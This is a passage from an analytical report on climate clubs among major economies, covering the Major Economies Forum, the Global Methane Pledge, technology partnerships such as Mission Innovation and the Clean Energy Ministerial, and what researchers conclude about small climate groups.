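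Under the Paris Agreement, members no longer had to agree on shared targets, as they had failed to do in 2009. The White House (2021) described the revived forum as a "launchpad" for joint efforts. The United States would propose a voluntary goal, and any member could sign up. In effect, Biden was recruiting voluntary coalitions from a group that the Bush administration had assembled for its large share of global emissions.

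### Three more leaders' meetings

Leaders met again by video on 17 September 2021, six weeks before the Glasgow COP. The main outcome was the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU had initiated. Argentina, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico and the United Kingdom said they intended to join. The meetings of 17 June 2022 and 20 April 2023 produced 12 more initiatives, according to the chair's summaries (White House 2022, 2023).

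| Year | Initiative | Goal | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Methane from oil and gas | End routine flaring by 2030 | 11 |
| 2022 | Clean-energy demonstration plants | $90 billion of public money by 2026 | 9 |
| 2022 | Zero-emission vehicles | Half of new light-vehicle sales by 2030 | 10 |
| 2022 | Green shipping | Concrete steps at the next COP | 11 |
| 2022 | Fertiliser efficiency | $100 million by the next COP | 4 |
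| 2023 | Zero-emission vehicles | Over half of light vehicles sold worldwide by 2030 | 8 |
| 2023 | Shipping | Zero emissions by 2050 | 9 |
| 2023 | Deforestation | Coordinated investment | 9 |
| 2023 | Methane finance | $200 million by the next COP | 8 |
| 2023 | HFCs | More money for developing countries' phase-down | 8 |
| 2023 | Carbon capture and removal | Announcements by the next COP | 10 |
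| 2023 | Development banks | More climate finance | 13 |

The counts include the United States, and the EU counts as one supporter in addition to its individual members. The United States and the EU backed all 12 initiatives, while China and India attended both meetings but backed none. Brazil attended in 2023 and did not join the deforestation initiative, though it restated its goal of ending deforestation by 2030.

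Some of the goals also extended well beyond what the supporters controlled. Seven governments and the EU can't decide what share of vehicles sold worldwide will be electric, and in 2023 they promised only to work towards their own national sales targets. The $90 billion for demonstration plants included more than $50 billion in investments that the United States and the European Commission had already planned.

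In June 2022, eight forum participants reported on their 2030 pledges. Only Australia had a new figure, a cut of 43 percent from 2005 levels, which it had submitted the day before, according to IISD (2022). The other seven said stronger or updated pledges were coming. The Glasgow COP had already asked every country to revisit its target in 2022, so it is hard to give the forum much credit for these updates.

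At the forum's leaders' meeting in April 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed that rich countries reach net zero as close as possible to 2040 and emerging economies as close as possible to 2050 (United Nations' *Geopolitical Divisions ‘Must Not Torpedo World’s Climate Fight for 1.5°C’*). The chair's summary mentions his proposal but doesn't record any leader accepting it. The meeting appears to have been the forum's last at leader level.

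### A guest list instead of a membership

| Meeting | Missing from the original 17 | Added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Brazil, Canada, France, South Africa | Argentina, Bangladesh |
| June 2022 | Brazil, Russia, South Africa | Argentina, Chile, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |
| April 2023 | Russia, South Africa | Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |

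The host evidently invited countries for several reasons. Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam are large emitters that the original list left out. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were about to preside over COPs. Bangladesh's prime minister represented the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries particularly threatened by warming, which gave the meeting some of the representation for vulnerable countries that Eckersley wanted in her council. Norway and Chile emit little but were ready to join initiatives.

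Adding these countries did not make up for losing Russia, which was absent from both meetings held after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia emits more fossil CO2 than Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam combined. Iran, which emits more than any of those three, was never on the list. Even so, IISD put the forum's share of both world emissions and world GDP at roughly 80 percent in 2022, so coverage was not its main weakness.

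Attendance was also thinner than the lists suggest. China, Germany, India and Russia did not join the leaders' session at the September 2021 meeting, and their representatives met John Kerry separately afterwards. China sent its climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua, to all three meetings, and India sent its environment minister. The leaders of China and India, who could have made concessions that their officials could not, never took part.

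The advantage of a flexible guest list is that the host can change it as countries' emissions change, which the fixed list of 2007 did not allow. But nobody published a rule for who would be invited, and the list changed every time. A government therefore has a seat only as long as the host wants it there, and has little reason to keep the forum going if the host loses interest.

### The methane pledge

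The Global Methane Pledge is the best test of the new approach among these initiatives, because it has a numerical target, a deadline and several organisations monitoring progress. Methane escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines, landfills, rice fields and cattle. It stays in the atmosphere for only about 12 years, so cutting it slows warming sooner than cutting CO2 does. Governments that sign the pledge agree to help cut global methane emissions by at least 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030.

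About 100 governments joined the Global Methane Pledge at its Glasgow launch in November 2021, and by 2026 it had 159 countries plus the EU. This looks like the growth Naím hoped for, though the signatories' obligations are very light. They subscribe to a global target rather than a national one (Hoppe and Scheewel 2026, *Global Methane Pledge*), which probably helped to attract so many. When Australia joined in 2022, its government stressed that the commitment was "aspirational" and "non-binding", and ruled out any law or tax to reduce livestock emissions.

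China, India and Russia, three of the five largest emitters of methane, did not join the pledge. In 2021 China alone emitted more than the two largest signatories, the United States and Brazil, combined. Hoppe and Scheewel calculate that the pledge includes 80 percent of countries but 61 percent of emissions. This is close to the reverse of Naím's magic number, since the pledge has a great many members but only some of the largest emitters.

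The gap in coverage makes the goal much harder to reach. If the signatories produce a share s of world methane and everyone else's emissions stay level, the signatories must cut their own by

0.30 / s

If s is 0.61, the required cut is 49 percent. The International Energy Agency says only that the pledge covers "more than 50%" of methane emissions from human activity, and if the share were exactly half, the required cut would be 60 percent. Neither cut is realistic by 2030. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025*, a UN assessment, finds that using every available technique in every country would bring world methane emissions 32 percent below the 2020 level. The 30 percent goal is therefore only just within reach even if China, India and Russia also do all they can.

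### Methane emissions since the pledge

| World methane emissions from human activity | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 352 |
| 2030, as forecast when governments negotiated the pledge | 383 |
| 2030, under current law | 369 |
| 2030, if countries fully carry out their plans | about 325 |
| 2030, the pledge's goal | 246 |
| 2030, if every country uses every available technique | 238 |

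These figures come from the same UN assessment, apart from the goal, which is 70 percent of the 2020 figure. Under current law, emissions will rise by 5 percent over the decade, while full delivery of existing plans would lower them by about 8 percent. The most encouraging result in the table is the 14 million tonne drop in the forecast for 2030. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition attributes this drop to new waste rules in Europe and North America and to slow growth in natural gas markets. The pledge may have encouraged some of the waste rules, but it had no obvious connection to the gas markets.

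Fossil fuels cause about 35 percent of methane emissions from human activity. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts their total at 124 million tonnes a year. Oil and gas producers now leak about 10 percent less per unit of output than in 2019, but they produce more, so the total they leak is about the same.

The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* states that most signatories have yet to take concrete action. Laws now in place worldwide would cut methane from oil and gas by about 20 percent by 2030 and from coal by 12 percent. The IEA also found that the signatories' national climate pledges, taken together, imply a rise of around 15 percent in their total methane emissions between 2020 and 2030.

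That last figure is hard to reconcile with the UN assessment, which projects a fall under existing plans. The two differ partly because the UN figure covers the whole world and includes separate methane plans that many governments have left out of their national pledges. The IEA figure is also inflated because many countries measure their targets against a high forecast of what they would otherwise emit. The true figure may lie between the two, but by either estimate the world will miss the goal by a wide margin.

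Some cuts can be traced to particular sites. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites to find large leaks and alerts the government concerned. By November 2026 it had counted 46 large sources in 13 countries that operators had dealt with, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). The latest five together released 125,000 tonnes of methane, about 0.1 percent of a year's methane from fossil fuels. Governments and companies answered only about 12 percent of the alerts in 2025, the IEA found, and an answer does not always lead to a repair.

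### Signatories and non-signatories

Hoppe and Scheewel found no evidence that signatories do better than other countries. They compared ten large emitters from each group between 2020 and 2024. Emissions rose in nine of the signatories and seven of the non-signatories, and fell slightly in the other four countries. To stay on course for the goal, emissions would have had to fall by an average of 3 percent of the 2020 level each year.

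The comparison is suggestive but doesn't measure the pledge's effect. Countries chose whether to sign, and those with fast-growing herds or gas industries might have seen even larger increases without it. The pandemic held down oil and gas production in 2020, which makes it an awkward starting year. Many national inventories also multiply output by a standard leakage rate instead of measuring leaks, so they can miss repairs.

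The records of individual countries are more informative. Nigeria already had a target for methane from oil and gas when it joined the pledge, but joining seems to have sped up its progress, and it has since introduced methane regulations. Australia has not set a national methane target, and its own projections show methane emissions falling 1.5 percent over the decade.

The United States, the largest signatory, was still part of the pledge in November 2025, but the Trump administration had weakened its methane rules, according to Inside Climate News' *International Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Super Pollutant Falls Short*. Oil and gas companies now have until January 2027 to meet several requirements, and Congress has delayed a charge on excess emissions until 2034. China never signed but has its own methane plan, and the IEA cites studies suggesting that tighter rules and changes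 in production have slowed the growth of emissions from its coal mines. Knowing whether each government had signed would not have helped predict these changes.

Cost does not fully explain the slow progress either. The IEA estimates that companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of methane from fossil fuels at no net cost, because the captured gas is worth more than the equipment costs. Free riding should therefore be less of an obstacle than it is for CO2, as with fuel subsidies. Yet the promise alone did not get most governments to regulate.

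The EU's methane regulation gives exporters a stronger incentive than the pledge, which has no comparable penalty. From 2030 the regulation will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on leakage, so an exporter that ignores the problem could lose customers. American officials have urged the EU to ease the rules, which suggests that they expect the rules to have an effect. The EU's policy cannot be credited entirely to the pledge, since the European Commission had published a methane strategy in October 2020, a year before Glasgow.

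### New conveners for the pledge

In June 2026 Canada and the EU issued a statement as the pledge's co-conveners (Government of Canada's *Canada-European Union Joint Statement on the United Nations Secretary-General’s Call to Action* (2026)). They also hosted a ministerial meeting on methane at COP31 that November. The pledge therefore outlasted the American government's interest in it, but the forum that launched it did not. Other governments were willing to run the pledge, and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition was already doing much of the routine work.

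Support from the signatories was less impressive. At COP31, a new declaration on turning the pledge into laws and investment plans had seven initial backers, including Canada, Germany, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, according to UA.News' *France proposes methane target for oil and gas sector by 2030*. Donors promised more than $480 million for methane and related pollutants. But according to the same report, tracked spending on methane cuts fell from $7.7 billion in 2021 to $5.2 billion in 2023, about 4 percent of what the goal requires each year.

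### The ministerial with three hosts

In 2017 the EU, Canada and China convened a climate meeting in Montreal, which became a yearly event called the Ministerial on Climate Action. Like the MEF's ministerial meetings, it brings together large economies and the COP presidency to discuss the coming negotiations in private, and it adopts nothing binding. The main difference is that three governments convene it jointly. It continued through the MEF's return in 2021 and later disappearance.

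Attendance at the Ministerial on Climate Action (MOCA) has stayed fairly steady. Agence Europe counted 31 countries in 2019, and 25 governments came to Toronto in the autumn of 2025. The tenth meeting, in Brussels on 22 and 23 June 2026, drew 25 countries besides the hosts, including Turkey and Australia, which were to lead COP31 together (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *Outcome of the 10th Ministerial on Climate Action (MOCA)*, 2026). China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there, without naming Trump, that cooperation must not be "weakened by the absence of individual leaders" (Pacheco, *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says*, 2026).

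The meetings have produced as little as the MEF did in its first period. The chairs' summary of the Toronto meeting, *9th Ministerial meeting on climate action* (Government of Canada, 2025), contains no new target. It records that ministers supported the Paris Agreement, exchanged views on finance and wished the Brazilian hosts of the next COP well. In Canada's account of the Brussels meeting, *Minister Dabrusin drives climate action, clean growth, and economic competitiveness at MoCA* (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026), the closest thing to a new target is the country's existing goal of giving C$13 billion to developing countries over five years.

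Sharing the role of host has kept the talks going but has not made them more productive. The arrangement hasn't faced a real test, because all three hosts still support the Paris Agreement. Nobody knows whether two of them would continue if the third left, as the MEF's only host did twice.

### The forum in 2026

Dialogue Earth warned in 2022 that the forum would have to go beyond "showcasing exclusive US leadership" to last. It recommended giving other members room to negotiate with one another, so that the forum would stay relevant if American interest declined again. But Biden convened the 2022 and 2023 meetings, chose their themes and invited the other members to join the United States in initiatives it had prepared.

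There is no sign that the forum was active in November 2026, by which time its only regular convener had largely withdrawn from climate diplomacy. Ministers or officials may have met under its name after April 2023, and no government seems to have formally abolished it, which would be difficult because it has no charter or secretariat. The other members could revive the forum, but they showed no interest in doing so between 2017 and 2021, and the governments most likely to try already have the ministerial.

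## Technology partnerships between major economies

The Clean Energy Ministerial is the one body created through the MEF that still meets. In 2010 it took over the Technology Action Plans that the forum's members had written the year before, and it kept meeting while the forum was idle. Small groups may therefore do better when they share technology than when they divide emission cuts. A country that makes its steelworks more efficient keeps much of the benefit, as does one that ends fuel subsidies.

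*International technology-oriented agreements to address global climate change* (de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes agreements to exchange knowledge, to do research together, to transfer technology, and to promote its use through mandates, standards or subsidies. Mandates and standards do the most to change what companies build, but they impose costs that governments have to defend at home. The four partnerships below mostly exchanged knowledge or supported research.

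| Body | Members | Money | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | Six, later seven | About $200 million in public pledges by 2008 | Closed in April 2011 |
| Clean Energy Ministerial | About 30 governments | Voluntary contributions to a small secretariat | Active in 2026 |
| Mission Innovation | 20 governments, later 25 | Members' own research budgets | Missed its spending goal but continued |
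| US–China Clean Energy Research Center | Two | At least $150 million over its first five years, part of it private | Lapsed after its second phase |

### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

Ministers from Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the partnership in Laos in July 2005, to general surprise. Japan was the only one of the six with a binding Kyoto target. According to an IISD study of the Japanese steel industry, Japan reportedly joined at the last minute because the Americans worried that it would push for emissions targets. Canada joined in 2007. New Zealand, Russia and Mexico also expressed interest, McGee reports, but the partnership admitted no one else. This was contrary to Naím's later advice that small deals should stay open.

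The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate worked through eight task forces, five for energy-intensive sectors such as steel and cement and three for energy supply. Companies took part, but environmental groups could not attend. China and India each co-chaired two task forces but chaired none, according to a partnership fact sheet.

By 2009 the Asia-Pacific Partnership's governing committee had approved more than 170 projects. An equal split of the $200 million in public pledges would give each project about $1.2 million, enough for surveys and workshops but not for new industrial plants. The United States government proposed $52 million for the 2007 fiscal year, according to its fact sheet *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006). The governments expected companies to pay much of the remaining cost.

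The steel task force is the best documented. Its members planned to survey their steel industries, agree on indicators, set "ambitious but realistic milestones", inspect plants and then install better equipment. Japanese experts visited plants in China and India and reported that energy efficiency could improve by 2 to 17 percent. The United States led work on a handbook of clean steelmaking methods. Australia led the project to put those methods into use, but the task force halted it, apparently for lack of money. Members then mainly looked for international funds that might pay for it.

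Setting milestones was no easier. Australia and Canada wanted targets that matched their national policies and the UN talks. Japan and South Korea wanted a separate target for each steelmaking process, while the United States wanted a single average for each country. China thought 2020 was too far away, and India thought targets should be optional. In 2009 the members agreed to let each country's steel industry decide whether to set a target. The partnership had avoided binding emissions targets from the start, but a similar dispute arose as soon as its members tried to measure progress in one industry.

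The task force estimated that ten technologies could in theory cut the seven members' CO2 emissions by 129 million tonnes a year. (IISD's study has "129 tonnes", presumably a misprint.) Nobody seems to have published a figure for actual cuts. IISD concluded that the handbook was the task force's only product and noted that China had missed four of its nine meetings.

Some equipment reached Indian steelworks later. Fujimoto (2015), in *Technology transfer initiatives by Japanese steel industry*, reports that Japanese engineering companies had installed ten units that recover heat from red-hot coke and five turbines that generate electricity from blast-furnace gas. The partnership's handbook was one source for a list of technologies suited to India. But a collaboration between India and Japan alone, begun in 2011, promoted those technologies, and Fujimoto credits a Japanese government demonstration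 project with prompting the ten heat-recovery units. He worked for Japan's largest steelmaker, so he had reason to present the collaboration favourably. Even in his account, the equipment was installed when Japan wanted to sell it, India wanted to buy it, and a government paid to demonstrate it.

The Asian Development Bank's *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* dates the partnership's formal end to 5 April 2011. By then, the governments that had championed it in Washington and Canberra had lost office. Its members called it a success. *Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy* (Fujiwara 2012) draws on a study for the European Commission in which most participants valued the exchange of information and the contacts they made, but named a lack of funding and a limited capacity to collect data as barriers. These responses are evidence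 of what participants gained from the meetings, but they do not measure any effect on emissions.

### The Clean Energy Ministerial

The MEF's leaders also agreed at L'Aquila to a partnership on low-carbon technology. By December 2009 members had published ten Technology Action Plans, on subjects including solar power, wind, smart grids, efficient buildings and carbon capture. The plans described actions that governments could take but did not assign them to anyone. In July 2010 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, hosted the first Clean Energy Ministerial in Washington, where ministers launched 11 initiatives. One of these absorbed the steel, cement and power task forces of the Asia-Pacific Partnership.

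Much as in the revived MEF, a member of the Clean Energy Ministerial can propose an initiative and others join if they wish, but the host does not control the arrangement. A different country hosts each year, and the ministerial's *Who we are* describes a small secretariat and a rotating steering committee of ten members, co-chaired by the last host and the next one. In October 2024, members extended the secretariat for three years and agreed to pay for it through voluntary contributions (Clean Energy Ministerial, 2024).

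The Clean Energy Ministerial mostly reports its results as counts of activities. It lists more than 1,000 participants, 50 side events, 40 outcomes and two new initiatives for its 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea (Clean Energy Ministerial, 2025). The 40 outcomes of the previous meeting included a carbon-management campaign and guidelines on gender equality and diversity, according to the US Department of Energy. These activities may be worthwhile, but counting them doesn't show how much clean energy anyone built.

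The ministerial's electric vehicle initiative set a verifiable goal of 20 million electric cars on the world's roads by 2020. About 10 million were on the road by then, and the total passed 20 million two years later. The initiative gave governments a place to compare policies and produced a widely used annual report on the market. But sales grew mainly where governments subsidised buyers or regulated carmakers, above all in China and Europe, and these governments had industrial reasons to do so with or without the initiative.

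The Clean Energy Ministerial was still active in mid-2026. Nearly 300 people from more than 25 countries attended its officials' meeting in Brussels that June, where they discussed a possible campaign for efficient air conditioners (Clean Energy Ministerial, *2026 CEM Senior Officials' Meeting Key Takeaways*, 2026). Ethiopia, Spain and Uganda had recently joined its initiative on heavy industry (Clean Energy Ministerial, *Clean Energy Quarterly Q2 2026*, 2026). Saudi Arabia was preparing to host the next ministers' meeting in October.

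### Mission Innovation and the doubling pledge

On 30 November 2015, the opening day of the Paris conference, 20 governments launched Mission Innovation, each aiming to double its public spending on clean-energy research within five years. The founders included China, the United States, India, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The European Commission and four more countries joined later. The founding group was about the size Naím had recommended and accounted for most of the world's public spending on clean-energy research.

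Doubling each member's own budget avoided a negotiation over shares. It also meant very different increases, with the United States adding $6.4 billion a year and India about $70 million. Each government chose its own baseline period and decided what counted as clean energy, which could include nuclear power and carbon capture.

The members together spent about $15 billion a year at the start. By the end of the period, they reported spending roughly $5 billion to $6 billion more a year, an increase of a third to two fifths. The table compares this with some simple alternatives.

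| Case | Yearly spending after five years |
|---|---|
| Budgets keep up with inflation of 2 percent | $16.6 billion |
| Budgets grow by 5 percent a year | $19.1 billion |
| What members reported | about $20 billion to $21 billion |
| Every member except the United States doubles | $23.6 billion |
| Every member doubles | $30 billion |

Donald Trump's election does not fully explain the shortfall. If American spending had stayed level and every other member had doubled its own, the total would still have been higher than what members reported. American spending rose. In 2017 Trump proposed cutting the budget of the Energy Department's office for efficiency and renewables by about two thirds, but Congress increased it.

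It is harder to determine how much of the reported increase was due to the pledge. The new money is

actual spending − spending without the pledge

and nobody can observe the second amount. If budgets would have grown by 5 percent a year anyway, they would have reached $19.1 billion, and only $1 billion to $2 billion of the yearly increase would be new. If they would have stayed level, all $5 billion to $6 billion would be.

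A government's announcements do not show whether it raised spending because of the Mission Innovation pledge. On 25 November 2015, five days before Mission Innovation was launched, the British Treasury announced that it would double spending on its energy innovation programme. Although this came before the launch, governments had been negotiating the pledge for months, so ministers may have approved the money because they expected to announce it in Paris. Conversely, the American increase counted as progress towards the pledge even though the president at the time had tried to cut the budget.

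Members could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing their planned budgets for the next five years before they made the pledge. Later spending above those plans would have been better evidence that the pledge had an effect, though governments expecting this comparison would have had reason to publish low figures. The figures would still have needed adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, because a budget can rise in dollars without paying for any more research.

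In 2021 Mission Innovation began a second phase without a collective goal to double spending. Members now work on "missions" with technical aims, such as cutting the cost of clean hydrogen to $2 a kilogram by 2030. These aims are easier to check than a spending pledge because anyone can compare prices, but prices depend on far more than the members' research. Britain has hosted the secretariat since 2017, and members announced continued support for it in 2024. They were due to meet again in Busan in 2025, alongside the Clean Energy Ministerial. It is less clear how active the missions were in 2026.

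### The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in Beijing in November 2009, a month before the Copenhagen conference. It had no building of its own, and universities, national laboratories and companies from both countries formed three consortia to work on cleaner coal, electric and efficient vehicles, and buildings. The two countries were to provide at least $150 million over five years, in equal shares. The American government contributed $37.5 million, which its research partners had to match. The government's contribution averaged $7.5 million a year, about a tenth of one percent of the research budget that the United States later declared to Mission Innovation.

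American companies worried that they would lose designs to Chinese competitors. The two governments therefore agreed on terms for intellectual property before most of the work began. In outline, they were as follows:

- Participants kept the inventions they already owned and decided for themselves whether to license them.
- An invention made by one side's researchers belonged to that side, and partners in the other country could negotiate a licence.
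- When researchers from both countries made an invention together, each side could use it at home, and they would negotiate the rights for other countries.

These terms made it safer for a company to join, but they also let it keep its most valuable designs out of the project. Much of the research ran in parallel in the two countries, and jointly owned patents appear to have been rare. The centre may still have succeeded, because researchers can learn a great deal from one another's tests without inventing anything together, but the value of those contacts is hard to measure.

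Obama and Xi Jinping extended the centre as part of their joint announcement in November 2014, and it later took on heavy trucks and water use in energy production. The second phase was to run until 2020. The governments did not start a third, and the centre has no direct successor.

### Why these groups were easier to found

The partnerships required very little of their members. The Asia-Pacific Partnership's $200 million was a small sum for seven governments whose countries made up more than half of the world economy. Finance ministries had little reason to object, and no legislature had to ratify anything. Members also did not have to agree on how to divide the work. If India had no interest in a carbon capture project, the others could go ahead without it. At L'Aquila, by contrast, India's refusal helped block a global emissions goal for everyone.

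Energy ministries and laboratories also keep much of their staff when governments change. In June 2017, days after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, his energy secretary, Rick Perry, attended the Clean Energy Ministerial in Beijing. In 2018 the United States, Canada and Japan started a nuclear power initiative within the ministerial, and the initiative was still part of the ministerial's work in 2026. The Trump administration could use the ministerial to work on technologies it favoured and leave the rest to other countries.

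The Asia-Pacific Partnership and the US–China centre also relied on specialists, yet both ended, so continuity among officials does not fully explain which bodies survived. The two that survived had more members and did not depend on one government. The Clean Energy Ministerial moved its secretariat from the US Energy Department to the IEA in Paris in 2016, before Trump took office. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, by contrast, still had an American chair and an American support office in 2009. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of shared hosting from that of a broad agenda, but the MEF's history also suggests that shared hosting matters.

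Technology partnerships compare less favourably with emissions talks when judged by results. They reached agreement more often because they were agreeing to smaller things. When they tried something demanding, such as common steel targets or a doubling of research budgets, they either failed to agree or fell well short. Technology did advance quickly in these years. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by around 90 percent in the 2010s, but mainly because subsidies in Germany and other countries created a market and Chinese manufacturers competed to supply it. Partnerships may have helped a little, but nobody has shown by how much.

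### Keeping results in and competitors out

Useful knowledge is hard to keep within a group. The Asia-Pacific Partnership put its steel handbook on the internet, where steelmakers in non-member countries such as Brazil and Turkey could read it. This helps the climate, because a method that saves coal in seven countries can save it in others too. But because the handbook was not reserved for members, it gave outsiders no reason to join. Free riding by outsiders may also be one reason the members paid so little.

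Technology that brings a commercial advantage is harder to share, because its owners can withhold it and usually want to. Even in steel, a mature industry, the task force needed rules to protect companies' data, and it never published the preliminary results of an energy use and technology survey that its consultants presented in 2010. Solar cells, batteries and electric cars are even more sensitive. When the United States and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

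In 2009, Americans feared that China would take their advanced designs. China now leads several of these industries and has designs of its own to protect. In July 2025 it began to require export licences for some technology used to make battery cathodes. A new research centre would therefore need terms that reassured Chinese companies as well as American ones, and companies from either country could still keep their best work out of it.

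## What researchers conclude about the results

Most researchers who have compared small climate groups find that the groups gave governments a place to talk and exchange technical knowledge, but can trace few emission cuts to them. They disagree about why. Sceptics blame conflicts of interest that a change of forum does not remove. More hopeful scholars reply that nobody has yet tried a small group with strong incentives, and their models suggest that one could work.

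### Comparisons of existing groups

The earliest comparisons cover several groups at once. Weischer, Morgan and Patel examined 17 climate clubs in 2012. They concluded that the clubs were little more than forums for political dialogue, according to a 2016 review by Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues in *Climate change mitigation*. The review reports that Steinar Andresen reached a similar verdict in 2014. His cases included the MEF, the G20, the Asia-Pacific Partnership and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which works on methane, soot and other short-lived pollutants. He called them "discussion clubs" that had done very little to cut emissions.

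Unger and Thielges studied fewer cases in more depth. They deliberately chose three very different groups: the G20, the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, and the Under2 Coalition of states, regions and cities, which California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg started in 2015. They read the groups' documents and conducted 18 interviews in 2018 and 2019. For each group, they examined who belonged, what it did for the climate and what its members gained from it.

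| | G20 | Climate and Clean Air Coalition | Under2 Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 19 countries and the EU | Well over 100 governments and other organisations | About 220 states, regions and cities |
| Direct emission cuts | None | Some, through small projects | Some, through small projects |
| Main strength | Attention from leaders | Technical help and expertise | A voice for governments that have no seat at the UN talks |
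| Main weakness | Conflicting interests | Inactive members and competing priorities | Only 31 members reported policy action in 2018 |

The direct emissions cuts were tiny. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition reported that its projects had avoided 12,668 tonnes of methane from oil and gas in 2016 and 2017, about 0.004 percent of annual human-caused methane emissions. Unger and Thielges still consider the three groups useful because they prepare for later cuts by raising awareness and building networks, but saw no sign that any of the groups had overcome free riding.

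The researchers' most relevant finding for Naím's argument is that conflicting interests hampered all three groups, regardless of size. They suggest that a group's ability to find common ground matters more than its size. But three cases cannot settle this, because the groups also differ in how countries became members. Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20 because of their economic weight, whereas members of the other two groups chose to join a climate initiative.

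The most recent assessment, Unger's *Climate club politics* (2026), reviews 136 publications, most of which analyse hypothetical clubs. She found little reason to think that real clubs lead climate policy, based on the smaller number of studies that examine them. She cites Forner and Díaz, who examined 93 climate alliances in 2023 and found that numerical goals were rare. She also cites Koppenborg's 2025 study of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to stop burning coal for power. Most members either used no coal when they joined or were already far along in phasing it out.

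These conclusions are less independent than they look, because the same few groups appear in study after study and later reviews rely on earlier ones. For example, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) cite Andresen when they conclude in *Climate clubs* that the MEF never agreed on actual emission cuts. Researchers also use "club" loosely. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition had 223 members by Unger's count, so its record provides little evidence about the merits of small groups. The evidence on groups of major emitters comes mainly from the MEF, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Partnership, although the KU Leuven researchers reached similar conclusions about the first two.

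### Falkner's three arguments for small groups

Falkner separates three arguments that advocates of small groups often treat as one: bargaining is easier with fewer parties, a small group can offer its members benefits that outsiders do not get, and large powers will take more responsibility for the climate if they have a privileged place in the negotiations.

He accepts that bargaining is easier in a small group but thinks this achieves little by itself. A government that wants to avoid costly cuts will still want to avoid them in a meeting of 20, and leaving it out reduces coverage. He still sees value in regular talks among large emitters, which can build trust and give the UN negotiations some momentum. His example is the joint American and Chinese announcement of 2014.

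Advocates often point to trade as proof that small groups can do more. In 1947, 23 countries founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They completed five rounds of negotiations in the first 20 years, and by April 2015 the WTO had 161 members, the kind of growth Naím hoped for.

Falkner replies that GATT's members gained from the agreement itself. A country might give up 5 by making a concession and gain 8 from the concessions of others. In a trade deal, the others can deny market access to a country that offers nothing, so joining brings a net gain of 3 and staying out brings nothing. In a climate deal with the same number of negotiators, the others' emission cuts help every country, so staying out brings the full 8. GATT's founders also shared an interest in freer trade, whereas large emitters' main shared short-term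 interest is avoiding expensive commitments.

Falkner then considers three ways in which a climate group could make membership valuable:

- It could offer other advantages, such as better technology or lower energy bills. But governments have good reason to pursue these anyway, and the main obstacles to clean technology are domestic.
- It could pay reluctant countries to cut emissions. The largest sums would have to go to emerging economies that compete with the donors, so he doubts that donors would pay enough.
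- It could punish outsiders with tariffs. He expects outsiders to challenge the tariffs instead of joining, much as the United States, China and India did when the EU tried to include foreign airlines in its carbon market.

The Montreal Protocol seems to contradict Falkner's doubts about sanctions, because its trade restrictions helped to attract nearly every country and nobody challenged them under trade law. Falkner explains that all the major economies had agreed to be bound by the protocol, so the restrictions only had to deal with the remaining holdouts and did not have to force a large power to join. He concludes that club benefits work best among countries whose interests already align, where they can lower costs and discourage cheating.

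The argument about responsibility has precedents too. Large powers have vetoes in the UN Security Council and more votes than others in the International Monetary Fund, which gives them a reason to support both institutions. Falkner thinks a similar privilege would not persuade large emitters to do much more about climate change. In his view, most of them want the freedom to set their own targets, which the UN talks could give them without a special council. He wrote this in July 2015, and the Paris Agreement gave them that freedom five months later.

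### What conference participants thought

A small group also needs some acceptance from countries outside it. Matthias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi of Linköping University asked participants at the 2013 and 2014 UN climate conferences which forums outside the UNFCCC were important "for effectively tackling climate change". According to ScienceNordic, they approached 1,500 people and received 922 responses.

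Respondents preferred forums like the UNFCCC, which are led by states and include many countries. Linköping University reports that support for clubs was weak everywhere except in Europe and North America. Europeans favoured economic clubs such as the OECD, while North Americans favoured climate clubs such as the MEF.

People who attend UN conferences probably value the UN process more than most, which may have lowered overall support for clubs. But this doesn't easily explain the difference between regions, since all respondents attended the same conferences. Clubs were most popular in the regions whose governments had founded most of them. The question asked about effectiveness, so the answers are only indirect evidence of whether respondents thought small groups had a right to decide.

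Opposition to small groups may also be less settled than the disputes at Copenhagen suggest. When Falkner and colleagues interviewed 24 diplomats, officials and academics some years later, only seven were familiar with the idea of a climate club. One interviewee said that a small group would be "a great idea" if it accounted for 80 percent of global emissions.

### A simulation of a growing club

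Hovi and colleagues are more hopeful because they study clubs that reward members. They summarise two papers from 2015 based on a simulation in which each country decides for itself whether to join. The model uses real data on countries' economies, emissions, populations and vulnerability to climate change. Its main assumptions are as follows:

- Every member spends 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions.
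- If every country joined, the avoided climate damage would be worth 3 percent of world output.
- One or more "enthusiastic" countries start the club and are willing to pay without any promise from others. They leave if, after negotiating with everyone else, they are worse off than they would be without a club.
- All other countries are "reluctant" and join only if membership brings them private benefits greater than the 1 percent it costs.

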